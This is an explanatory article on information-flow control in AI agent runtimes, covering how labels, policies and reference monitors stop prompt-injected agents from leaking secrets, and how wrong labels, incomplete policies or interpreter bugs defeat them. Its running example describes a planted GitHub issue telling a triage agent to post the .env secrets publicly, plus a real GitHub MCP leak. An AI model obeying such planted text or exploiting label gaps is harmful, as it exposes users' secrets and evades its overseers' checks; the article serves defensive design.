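# What must be trusted in AI agent runtimes that enforce security labels

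## What is a label-enforcing agent runtime, and what is a trusted computing base?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools. A tool is a function, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. The agent runtime is the ordinary software around the model that runs its plans, calls the tools and passes their results back. Some runtimes also attach a label to each piece of data the agent handles, recording how trustworthy the data is and who may read it. These runtimes check the labels before each tool call, so that an attacker who misleads the model cannot make the agent leak a secret or damage a system.

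That protection depends on the trusted computing base (TCB), the computer security term for all the components whose failure can break the guarantee. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee relies on a component, whether or not the component is trustworthy.

### The issue-triage agent

Most agents work in a cycle called the agent loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes. The runtime sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either text for the user or a structured request to call a tool with particular arguments. Only the runtime can execute a tool call, and it decides whether to do so. It then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model produces a final answer.

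Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents, describes an agent that triages issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people file against a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent uses `read_issue` to fetch an issue, `read_file` to fetch a file from the repository so that it can quote the source code, `post_comment` to publish a reply, and `write_file` to correct obvious typos. The runtime checks calls to `post_comment` and `write_file` because they are sinks, meaning tools that change something or send data out.

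Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. In Microsoft's example, the attacker files a believable report of a failed macOS build, with a linker error, and adds a paragraph made to look like a system message. In it, the attacker claims that the user is a maintainer who has already authorised access to the repository's secrets, and tells the agent to read `.env` (a file in which developers often keep passwords and keys), post the contents as a reply, and not mention the instruction. The model receives the bug report and the instruction as one continuous string, with no syntax separating them. If the model complies, the agent posts the secrets in a public comment one turn later.

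This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read while working. The example is invented, but Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a very similar attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub. A stranger opened an issue in a public repository asking for information from a private one. The agent was acting for a user with access to both, and it posted the private information in public.

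Developers can tell the model to treat tool results as data, or filter the text for suspicious passages. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails as security, because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. Developers can also have a person approve every action, but people who see many approval prompts start to click through them.

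### Labels and how they combine

Ordinary access permissions do not help either, because the agent is allowed both to read the file and to post comments. *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979) distinguishes access control, which governs who may open a container of information such as a file, from flow control, which governs where the contents may go afterwards. In Nibaldi's example, Smith may not read a certain file, so he gets his confederate Jones, who may, to copy it for him. Like Jones, the triage agent can read the file and pass its contents to someone who may not.

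Information-flow control addresses this by labelling the contents themselves. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a label has two independent parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is either trusted (the developer's instructions, an internal database) or untrusted (issue bodies, emails, web pages). Confidentiality is public, private or `user_identity`, which is for credentials and personal data.

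An agent constantly makes new data out of old data, so the runtime needs a rule for combining labels. The usual one comes from lattice theory. Labels form a set with a partial order, written ⊑, where *a* ⊑ *b* means that *b* is at least as restrictive as *a*. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is their least upper bound: the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. (A full lattice also has a greatest lower bound for each pair, but label tracking does not need it.) On simple scales the join is just the stricter value:

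trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ private = private

For a two-part label, the runtime takes the join of each part separately. The malicious issue is labeled (untrusted, public) and the `.env` file is labeled (trusted, private), so neither label is stricter overall. Their join is (untrusted, private), which describes the dangerous situation where a stranger's text and a secret are both in the same model's context.

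Confidentiality labels can also name people. The label is then the set of authorised readers, and since a smaller set is more restrictive, the join of two sets is their intersection. In Microsoft's example, a user called Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not authorised to see the figures yet, has written out of curiosity. A reply that the agent composes after reading both emails has the label

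{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. Had Priya copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. Nobody attacks anyone in this case. The labels catch an honest mistake by the same rule that catches an injection. Integrity labels can name people too, as the set of possible writers, and there the join is the union: anyone who could have contributed to either source could have contributed to the result.

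Label propagation is the rule that derived data takes the most restrictive combination of its inputs' labels. For a tool call, Costa and colleagues compute

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ labels(arguments) ⊔ labels(stored data the tool reads)

The formula needs initial labels, so when a tool such as `read_issue` brings in data from outside, the tool or whoever configured it must supply the label. There is no precise way to trace which parts of a language model's input shaped its output, so the runtime gives the output the join of the labels on everything the model received. The context label is the combined label of everything the planning model has read so far. After the model reads one untrusted issue, everything it produces later in that run counts as untrusted, unless the developer explicitly drops the issue from the context.

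Labels restrict an agent only when a policy refers to them. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows the agent to take a consequential action only if the label of the call and its arguments is trusted. The second, a confidentiality policy, allows data to leave through a channel only if every reader of that channel is allowed to read the data. If a runtime enforces only the confidentiality policy, an attacker can still steer the agent, but the policy limits what the attacker can achieve.

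In the triage agent the developer expresses both policies as tool annotations, which are declarations about a tool. The annotation on `write_file` rules out calls in an untrusted context, and the one on `post_comment` caps the context at public. Microsoft then runs the attack against an agent with these settings, on the assumption that the hidden instruction does fool the model:

| Tool call | Label of the result | Context label at the end | What the runtime does |
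|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` on the malicious issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | Allows the call |
| `read_file` on `.env` | trusted, private | untrusted, private | Allows the call |
| `post_comment` with the secret | none | untrusted, private | Stops it: the context exceeds the public cap |
| `write_file`, had the attacker asked for it | none | untrusted, private | Stops it: the context is untrusted |

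Depending on the configuration, "stops" means either refusing outright or asking a human for approval. The protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. But the model does read the secret, and only the label on that one file keeps the secret off the public page.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs have shaped most of the work on such runtimes, and both build on Dual LLM, an idea Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output, only a reference to it, such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can use that reference to have the software display or forward the output.

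Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this pattern when they designed CaMeL, which Willison described in April 2025. The pattern protects the choice of steps but not the data that passes between them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has tampered with them, the extracted address may be the attacker's own, and the assistant then follows the correct steps but sends the document to the attacker.

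CaMeL closes the gap by tracking that data. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree and executes it node by node, recording which values each new value came from. Each value carries tags, called capabilities in CaMeL, for its source and permitted readers. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. An email policy might allow messages to addresses the user already trusts and ask the user about any others.

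A plan for the triage agent might look like this:

```
issue = read_issue("our/repo", 42)
path = query_quarantined_llm("Which source file is at fault?", issue)
source = read_file(path)
post_comment("our/repo", 42, source)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before anyone has opened the issue, so the hidden paragraph cannot add a step, but it can still influence `path`. An attacker can use the same trick as with Bob's address to get the quarantined model to return `.env`. The interpreter records that `source` came from a private file and that the file's path came from a stranger's text, so with a suitable policy it blocks the last line.

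FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. The runtime adds the label tracking and policy checks described above. Its main refinement is a way to avoid raising the blunt context label. When a tool result arrives, the runtime compares the label of each part with the current context label and stores any part that would raise it in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name, which it can use as an argument in a later call. The runtime fills in the contents, with their label, just before that call runs.

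When a user asks an agent to forward three emails to a colleague as a chat message, the model can do so without reading the emails. The decision to send and the choice of recipient then come from a trusted context, and only the message body is untrusted. A policy can require the decision and the recipient to be trusted while allowing a body from any source. A runtime with a single label for the whole conversation could not enforce this policy.

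When the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, which raises the context label, or ask a quarantined model a question whose answer must fit a fixed format. Costa and colleagues add that format to the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and free text has no such limit. A policy may let a consequential action use a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source, on the grounds that an attacker can do little with one bit. This is called endorsement, the deliberate and authorised relaxation of an integrity label. The same step for a confidentiality label is called declassification.

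Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines office-style tasks with injection attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the suite. When they switched the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every planner they tried, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables was not enough without the checks. Hiding data does help the agent complete tasks while the checks are on. With policies enforced and OpenAI's o1 as the model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner.

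Microsoft now ships a version of FIDES in Agent Framework as an experimental feature for Python. It hides untrusted results by default, and in that mode the triage agent's main model never receives the text of the malicious issue.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Microsoft explains that the policy engine can be deterministic because it ignores the model's judgement and relies on labels that an attacker cannot manipulate. The software therefore has to prevent attackers from manipulating the labels, and operating-system designers worked out what that requires some fifty years ago.

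In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of the panel that studied the problem. The threat was a legitimate user who writes programs to subvert the system from inside. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user is authorised to do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) traces the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

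The panel made three demands of any mechanism that implements a reference monitor:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that confinement while most of GCOS III was running, including when the system did input and output on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have helped, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. It was not safe from tampering either, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. In Anderson's view, when a team of testers finds no flaw, the security of the system is still unknown.

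All three demands carry over to agents. A runtime that kept its policies in a file the agent could change through `write_file` would not be tamper-proof. The demand for small size is a good reason to put enforcement in ordinary code, which it may be possible to analyse completely, rather than in the language model, which nobody can fully analyse. Anderson also concludes from the second demand that any programs exempt from checking become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other demands themselves. In Agent Framework, the developer lists tools that are exempt because they may run even in an untrusted context, including `read_issue`. By Anderson's rule, each tool on the list enlarges the part of the system that must be correct.

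The phrase "trusted computing base" had appeared by 1979. Nibaldi uses it for the result of a design procedure that identifies every function protection depends on, separates those functions from the rest of the system, and isolates them against tampering. The base includes hardware and firmware as well as software. A month later, *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) defined it as the "totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system" and presented it as an implementation of Anderson's reference monitor. Only the base has to be correct for the rest of the system to obey the policy, however badly the rest is written. For the same reason, Nibaldi advised designers to keep everything unrelated to security out of the base.

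The term then entered official use with the evaluation criteria usually called the Orange Book. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, the centre's predecessor published the criteria on 15 August 1983, and the Department of Defense adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985.

The 1979 specification takes its security rules from a mathematical model by Bell and LaPadula, in which a program may read only data at or below its own security level and write only at or above it. Nibaldi warned that both rules fail if someone classifies an object wrongly at the start or reclassifies it arbitrarily later. Her remedy was to have the trusted computing base itself create every object and assign its level. An agent runtime rarely has that much control, because its data comes from issue trackers, mailboxes and other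 companies' servers, and its labels come from whoever wrote or configured the tools. The trusted part therefore extends well beyond the code that performs the checks.

### The trusted parts of an agent runtime

The trusted computing base of the triage agent and similar agents consists of the parts below. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages and the planning model are trustworthy.

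- The enforcement code computes the joins, maintains the context label and consults the policy before every call to a sink. In CaMeL this is the interpreter. In Agent Framework it is the middleware, which runs before and after each tool call, together with the store that holds hidden variables.
- The policies, including the annotations on sinks, define what the enforcement code will allow. If the developer forgets the public cap on `post_comment`, the runtime has no confidentiality limit to enforce there, however well its code works.
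- The tools' own code has to do what the runtime assumes it does, and nothing more. A version of `read_file` that also sent file contents to an outside logging service would leak the secret without any call to a sink.
- The labels on tool results have to match the true origin and sensitivity of the data. Suppose `read_file` returned `.env` with the label public. The context would stay public, and `post_comment` would pass its confidentiality check with the secret in the comment. This is mislabelling: giving data a label less restrictive than its origin or sensitivity requires.
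- The tool servers supply many of these labels from outside the runtime. Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for discovering and calling tools on local or remote servers. GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results, marking files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Microsoft also shows a policy that asks a server for the members of a chat channel before it lets a message through, so a false answer from the server would produce a wrong decision.

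## What does the security argument assume, and what falls if an assumption is false?

The security argument for these runtimes concludes that an attacker's text cannot make the agent break the policy if the trusted parts listed above are all correct. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes two of these conditions in its claim that information-flow control eliminates prompt injection "when data is appropriately labeled and policies are correctly specified". The planning loop of FIDES shows where the argument depends on each condition.

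### The planning loop, line by line

Costa and colleagues present the loop as Algorithm 4 of their paper. They treat everything the tools can reach as one datastore, a collection of variables that each carry a label. For the triage agent, these variables would include the repository's files, its issues and its published comments. A tool is a function that takes the datastore and some arguments, and returns an updated datastore and a result. In simplified notation, the loop runs as follows:

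```
 1  loop(state, data, labels, message):
 2    state, action = planner(state, message)
 3    if action is Query(history, tools):
 4      reply = model(history, tools)
 5      label(reply) = label(history) ⊔ label(tools)
 6      continue the loop with reply
 7    if action is MakeCall(f, args):
 8      if policy(action) fails: abort
 9      data, result = f(data, args)
10      new = label(call) ⊔ labels(args) ⊔ labels of R(f)
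11      labels of W(f) = new;  label(result) = new
12      continue the loop with result
13    if action is Finish(answer): return answer
```

On line 2, the planner, which is ordinary code, receives the latest message and chooses whether to query the model, call a tool, or finish.

Lines 3 to 6 handle a query. The label on the model's reply, including any request to call a tool, is the join of the labels on the conversation and the tool descriptions.

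Lines 7 and 8 check a tool call against the policy, which receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. If the call breaks the policy, the loop aborts. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead had the runtime report the refusal to the planner, which could then try something else.

Line 9 runs the tool, and on line 10 the runtime applies the propagation formula to label the result. R(f) is the set of variables that tool *f* may read, and W(f), on line 11, is the set it may write. Every variable in W(f) gets the same label as the result. Line 13 returns the final answer to the user.

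Line 10 depends on R(f), not on what the tool actually read on line 9. R(f) is complete by definition in the mathematics, but in a running system somebody has to write the set down or write code to compute it, so it may be wrong.

R(f) is also coarse, because it depends on the tool and not on the arguments. Since `read_file` can open any file in the repository, R(`read_file`) includes `.env`, and the formula taken literally would label even the README as private. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues avoid this by using wrapper functions that label each item as the tool reads it. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes the same problem in Samos, a gateway that checks all traffic between an agent and its MCP servers and attaches labels to whole tools. Ntousakis proposes either that a file-reading tool report the repository's confidentiality with each result, or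 that developers split the tool into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. All three measures make the labels more precise, but each adds something that must be trusted. The split, for example, works only if `get_public_file` refuses to open private repositories.

The order of lines 8 and 10 matters too, because the runtime checks the call before it works out what the tool has read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient in a single call. The labels on the call and its arguments are harmless, so a monitor that checks only those labels will approve the call and detect the confidential data only after the email has been sent. The paper's system, also called APPA, adds the tool's declared reads to the label before the check and examines the actual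 result afterwards. A developer using the FIDES loop would need a policy that treats such a tool as a special case.

### What happens when R(f) leaves out a secret

Suppose that *f* reads a secret variable *s* that is missing from R(f). The label that the runtime computes on line 10 then leaves out label(*s*), which it should have included:

correct label = computed label ⊔ label(*s*)

In the triage agent, suppose *s* is `.env`, labeled (trusted, private), and the declared reads of `read_file` cover only public source files. The agent has already read the malicious issue, so the call and its arguments are (untrusted, public). The computed label is then (untrusted, public) when it should be (untrusted, private).

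No later step corrects the error. The planner joins the computed label to the context label, which stays public, and the model's next reply inherits that public label. When the model then issues a `post_comment` call with the secret as an argument, the policy on line 8 allows it, as designed. This is laundering, which means any step that leaves secret or untrusted data with a more permissive label without authorisation.

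Line 11 can spread the error to other tools. If *f* also saves a summary of what it read, the saved copy takes the same public label. Another tool may later open that summary and return it as public, even if its own list of reads is complete. A wrong W(f) does similar damage, because a variable that the set omits keeps its old label even after *f* writes a secret into it.

The omission can also be hard to notice. The computed label is still correct whenever label(*s*) ⊑ computed label, for instance because the agent has already read another private file. A test that opens another private file first will therefore pass, and the fault appears only when the omitted source is the first private data the agent reads.

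Listing too many variables in R(f) is safe because it only makes labels stricter than necessary, but the agent will then fail at more legitimate tasks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler device for the same purpose. Its runtime checks a complete plan before any tool runs. Each tool has a fixed output label that covers what cannot be inferred from the tool's arguments, such as that it returns sensitive records for a public query. The person who deploys the agent sets this label, and setting it too low has the same effect as leaving a source out of R(f).

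### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Costa and colleagues say that the loop can enforce explicit secrecy. Informally, this property rules out copying secret data directly to places where an attacker can see it.

To state it exactly, assume that the attacker can see every public variable in the datastore. Two datastores *d₁* and *d₂* are low-equivalent, written *d₁* =ʟ *d₂*, if they agree on every public variable, whatever secrets they contain. Take any run of the agent from *d₁*, complete or partial, and let *g* be the combined effect of its steps on a datastore. Explicit secrecy requires that

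for all *d₂* with *d₁* =ʟ *d₂*:  *g*(*d₁*) =ʟ *g*(*d₂*)

If someone replays the same steps on a datastore with different secrets, its public part must come out the same. A tool that copies `.env` onto a public page violates this, because changing the password in that file changes the page.

Noninterference is stronger. Let run(*d*) be the datastore that results when the agent starts from *d* and chooses its own steps. Noninterference requires that

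for all *d₁*, *d₂* with *d₁* =ʟ *d₂*:  run(*d₁*) =ʟ run(*d₂*)

Secrets may also change which steps the agent takes. For example, the agent might post the comment "see the deployment guide" only when `.env` contains a production key. The comment's wording never varies, so explicit secrecy holds, but noninterference fails because a reader who knows how the agent behaves can learn something about the file from whether the comment appears. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would more or less forbid the agent from calling any tool that may write public data after it has called one that may read secrets. They accept leaks through the choice of tool calls, timing and packet lengths as limits of the guarantee.

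The paper does not prove that the loop enforces explicit secrecy. Its appendix only defines the terms and proves a lemma about the execution rules.

Another gap in the definition is that only the datastore varies between *d₁* and *d₂*, while the conversation and the arguments of each tool call stay fixed. Once `read_file` has brought a password into the conversation, the call to `post_comment` counts as publishing a fixed piece of text, and replaying it with a different `.env` gives the same comment. Read literally, explicit secrecy therefore allows the leak in the triage example. The loop still stops that leak, because the call inherits the private context label. A definition suited to agents would have to let the conversation vary as well.

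### The premises that a proof would not check

Even a complete proof would rest on premises about particular code and particular settings:

- R(f) and W(f) contain everything that the tool's code reads and writes.
- The datastore includes every channel that an attacker can watch. Costa and colleagues mention that a web search may show up in a site's visitor statistics.
- The initial labels match the real origin of the data and its permitted readers.
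- The policy covers every sink and correctly identifies who can read what the sink sends.
- The runtime executes the loop as written, and no tool call goes around it.
- The model always gives the same reply to the same input. Costa and colleagues assume this to simplify the definitions, although real models usually choose their words partly at random. Treating the random numbers as one more input would probably fix it.

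If one of these assumptions is false, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the deployed system.

The AgentDojo experiments also don't show whether labels are right in practice. The benchmark came without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the suite targets it. This gave them a clear baseline for testing enforcement, but it meant that the integrity labels were correct for every field an attack targeted. Developers who label a real mailbox or issue tracker don't know in advance which fields attackers will target.

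### What five designs say they trust

The papers describe their assumptions in different ways. The comparison below covers FIDES, APPA, SPA, Samos and Prudentia, a planner that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES to reduce how often the agent has to ask a human.

| Design | What it trusts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The user's messages, the language models, the system messages, the tool descriptions, and the labels on data | Leaks through the choice of tool calls, timing or packet lengths |
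| Prudentia | The user, the planning model, the tools' code, the labels and the policies | Malicious tools |
| APPA | The reference monitor, the deployment settings, the declarations about tools, the authorities that approve exceptions, and the registered code that cleans, validates or labels data | Timing channels, badly built external tools, and general noninterference |
| SPA | The user's request, the label scales, the policy for each tool, and the link between each tool's name and its code | Attacks by the user, model failures unrelated to information flow, and side channels below the trusted computing base |
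| Samos | The tools' code, the gateway, and labels that people attach to each tool by hand | Integrity, and any distinction finer than high or low confidentiality |

All five depend on labels or policies that someone else supplies. Girrens and Wang criticise CaMeL because its guarantee depends on individually written tool policies being correct and complete. SPA applies a more uniform rule, but its per-tool policies must also be trusted, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that a wrong policy can let an unsafe plan through.

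The papers disagree mainly about whether to trust tools. In the FIDES paper, Costa and colleagues list tool descriptions among the things they trust and do not mention the tools' code. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, say that earlier designs of this kind trust the code too, and they make the same assumption. SPA allows for malicious tool authors and can run a tool in a container with no network access and a read-only file system. Ntousakis assumes that tools behave correctly, yet also recommends containers on the grounds that some tools are malicious.

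The designs also differ over whether to trust the language model. APPA places it outside the trusted computing base, and Kravchenko and colleagues claim that even a model under an attacker's full control cannot get a forbidden call through unless an authority is permitted to approve it. Prudentia has to trust its planning model, as its policy for tools that send data out shows. Such a tool may run if every recipient is allowed to read the data, or if the agent decided on the call in a trusted context. The second condition lets a user deliberately send private data to someone new, but it also lets the call through if the model picks the wrong recipient in a trusted context.

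### One wrong label in the triage agent

If `read_file` labels `.env` as public, the secret leaks through `post_comment`, as in the example above. Suppose that this is the only fault in the triage agent. After the agent reads the malicious issue and then `.env`, the context label is

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, public) = (untrusted, public)

The integrity part is still correct because a mistake in one part of the label does not change the other. If the attacker also asks for a change to the source code, the runtime therefore stops `write_file`.

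Suppose instead that `.env` has the right label but `read_issue` marks the stranger's issue as trusted. After both reads, the context is (trusted, private). The runtime blocks `post_comment` but allows `write_file`, so the attacker can have the agent edit the source code. If the developer gave `write_file` no confidentiality cap, the attacker can also have the agent write the secret into a public file, so a wrong integrity label can break confidentiality too. Such a leak is realistic. In the attack on GitHub's MCP server that Ntousakis analyses, the agent copied private information into the README of a public repository.

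How much one wrong label matters depends on how the policy combines the two parts. Here are three possible rules for a tool that sends data out, each with one label wrong and a model that obeys the attacker:

| Rule for the sending tool | If the secret is labelled public | If the attacker's text is labelled trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Every reader may see the data | Leak | Blocked |
| Every reader may see the data, or the context is trusted | Leak | Leak |
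| Every reader may see the data, and the context is trusted | Blocked | Blocked |

The triage agent uses the first rule for `post_comment`, and Prudentia uses the second for tools that send data. Under the third, which Costa and colleagues describe as giving strong guarantees, an attacker needs two wrong labels. But a triage agent that reads issues directly could not work under the third rule, because its context is always untrusted by the time it has to reply. Strict integrity rules generally reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. When Girrens and Wang switched on information-flow control in SPA, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks blocked untrusted tool output from reaching tools that require trusted input.

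Users can introduce the same kind of error, because Prudentia can prompt them to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, where one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. If the user endorses a malicious email, that one mistake approves all ten actions. It also lets the sending tools send to any recipient, since a trusted context satisfies their policy.

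Even when the labels and the code are sound, attacks can succeed if the policy omits a necessary rule. Kravchenko and colleagues have some evidence of this. They ran the FIDES mechanisms from Microsoft's Agent Framework on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows, with policies they wrote themselves. Attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of episodes, depending on the model, prompt and configuration, which is not much lower than the 30% to 39.5% with permissive controls. The policies left out several rules the tasks required, such as exact recipients and the order of certain steps. In another benchmark, the policy in one configuration left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded when the prompt encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions. Kravchenko and colleagues are promoting a rival system and say their results apply only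 to these configurations, so the figures do not measure how well FIDES can do.

The table below extends the triage example to the other trusted parts. Each row assumes that everything else is correct.

| Component | Fault | Guarantee lost | Guarantee kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement code | The join drops the confidentiality part of labels | Confidentiality at every sink | Integrity, if the code handles it separately |
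| Enforcement code | One route to a tool skips the check | Both guarantees for calls by that route | Checks on calls by other routes |
| Policy | `post_comment` has no public cap | Confidentiality at `post_comment` | The integrity check on `write_file`, and caps on other sinks |
| Label from `read_file` | `.env` is labelled public | Confidentiality of `.env` | Integrity, and confidentiality of other private data |
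| Label from `read_issue` | The issue is labelled trusted | Integrity for the rest of the run, and confidentiality at sinks that check only integrity | The public cap on `post_comment` |
| Declared reads | R(f) omits a private, trusted source | Confidentiality of that source and of copies the tool saves | Integrity |
| Tool code | `read_file` sends file contents to an outside server | Confidentiality of every file the tool can open | Checks on calls to other tools |
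| User, in Prudentia | The user endorses a malicious email | Integrity for later actions, and confidentiality at sending tools | Little at those tools, because they accept any trusted context |

### Is any of these a single point of failure?

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. Only the enforcement code comes close to being one, because every tool call depends on it. A wrong label on `.env`, for example, exposes only that file.

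The password in `.env`, however, stays private only if the label is right, the join works, `post_comment` has its cap, and `read_file` does not send the contents anywhere itself. Each of these is a single point of failure for the secret, and each new tool that can read the secret or send data out may add another.

A rough calculation shows how this adds up. Suppose an agent has 50 tools, and each has a 1% chance of a security-relevant fault, such as a wrong label or an undeclared read. These numbers are only illustrative. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is

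1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395, or 39.5%

With ten tools the chance would be 9.6%. Keeping it below 1% with 50 tools would require a fault rate of about 0.02% per tool, or one in 5,000.

Independence is a strong assumption here because developers often reuse the same code for many tools. Costa and colleagues used some generic wrappers to label the results of tools across several applications. Sharing code makes an agent less likely to have any fault, but a fault in that code can affect more tools. In the extreme case, where a single shared mistake has a 1% chance of occurring and breaks all 50 tools, the chance of at least one fault is only 1%. The average number of faulty tools is still 0.5, the same as when faults are independent.

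A fault leaks data only if an attacker gets text in front of the agent, the agent uses the faulty tool on something worth stealing, and a sink is available. The 39.5% is therefore the chance that at least one premise of the security argument is false, which is higher than the chance that someone exploits a fault.

### Does this only move trust from the model to the code?

One objection to these designs is that they move trust rather than remove it. A developer who uses labels trusts an interpreter or middleware, the policies, the code of every tool, and the people who label the data, instead of trusting the model to ignore instructions in a GitHub issue. These are more things to trust, and some of them fail more predictably than a model does. A model may refuse an injected instruction on some attempts, while a mislabeled file is exposed every time.

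The objection also concerns human oversight. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the main benefit of information-flow control is that agents need to ask for approval less often. On AgentDojo, a basic version reduced human interventions by up to 1.5 times with no loss of completed tasks, and Prudentia reduced them by up to 1.9 times compared with FIDES. But the runtime uses the labels to decide when to ask. If a label is wrong, the runtime does not ask, and nobody gets the chance to notice the leak. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that misconfigured tool declarations or data-cleaning code can create this kind of false assurance.

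It is better to have to trust code than a model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare a security system built on a language model to memory protection built on a chip whose no-execute bit, which stops the processor from running data as code, works only some of the time. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, and attackers can search systematically for harmless-looking inputs that make it fail. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component. Ordinary code doesn't inherently have these problems. A developer can read it, write a test that checks the label on `.env`, reproduce a failure, and fix it so that the same attack does not work again. Training a model to resist one injection does not ensure that it will resist the next.

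The reply is convincing about code, but much of the trusted part consists of labels and policies. Whether `.env` is private depends on what the developers keep in it and who they want to see it. Inspecting `read_file` shows which files it can open, but not which of them contain secrets. Inspecting code also can't show whether a policy is right, because a policy records a decision about who should receive what. When another company runs the tool server, the developers may not be able to inspect even the code.

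Models can also return to the trusted part of the system by deciding whether to lift a restriction. In APPA, the authority that approves an exception may itself be a language model. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it, though they caution that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. In both cases the decision is probabilistic, and a mistake could lift a restriction that an attacker wants removed. APPA limits the damage by setting in advance what each authority may approve and by making each approval valid for one exact call.

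Moving trust to code is an improvement for the enforcement code, because many deployments share it and one repair can benefit all of them. The improvement is less certain for labels and policies, because each deployment has its own and their quality depends on how well its developers check them.

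## How can enforcement code lose or misread a label?

Enforcement code must give every new piece of data the right label and compare labels correctly when the agent calls a tool. The join is a one-line rule, but the code must apply it in every operation that can create data. A programming language has dozens of these operations, and if the code misses one, secret data can come out of it without a secret label.

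### One missing case in an interpreter

An interpreter like CaMeL's keeps a label beside every value in the plan. The rules below belong to an invented interpreter, and the last one is wrong:

```
constant       ->  value,                  label (trusted, public)
variable       ->  stored value,           stored label
left + right   ->  left and right joined,  label(left) ⊔ label(right)
f"...{x}..."   ->  text with x filled in,  label (trusted, public)
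```

The programmer treated formatted text as a kind of constant and gave it a constant's label. A short plan for the triage agent shows the effect:

```
source = read_file(".env")              # trusted, private
a = "The file contains: " + source      # trusted, private
b = f"The file contains: {source}"      # trusted, public
post_comment("our/repo", 42, b)         # allowed
```

The variables `a` and `b` hold the same text. The runtime would refuse to post `a`, but it posts `b`. Ordinary tests would probably pass, because the comment has the text the programmer intended.

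Perl's taint mode labels input from outside a program as tainted and blocks its use in dangerous places such as shell commands. Many years after Perl introduced this mode, four functions that change the case of letters still returned untainted text when given tainted text, according to the public vulnerability record CVE-2011-1487. A script could therefore remove the label from a malicious string by converting it to lower case.

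Google's researchers published CaMeL's code so that others can reproduce their results. SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection*, a third-party summary of the repository, warns that the interpreter may contain bugs and may not be fully secure, and that the maintainers do not expect to fix bugs. This is normal for research code, but a company building a product on it has to check each operation itself.

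### What each operation requires

| Operation | What the new label must include | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, `b = a` | The label of `a` | Storing labels by variable name. If `a` and `b` are the same list and the plan adds a secret through `a`, then `b` keeps its old label |
| Containers | The labels of the items, and of any data that decided how many there are | Treating `len(matches)` as public when the search ran over private files |
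| String formatting | The label of every inserted value | Giving the text a constant's label |
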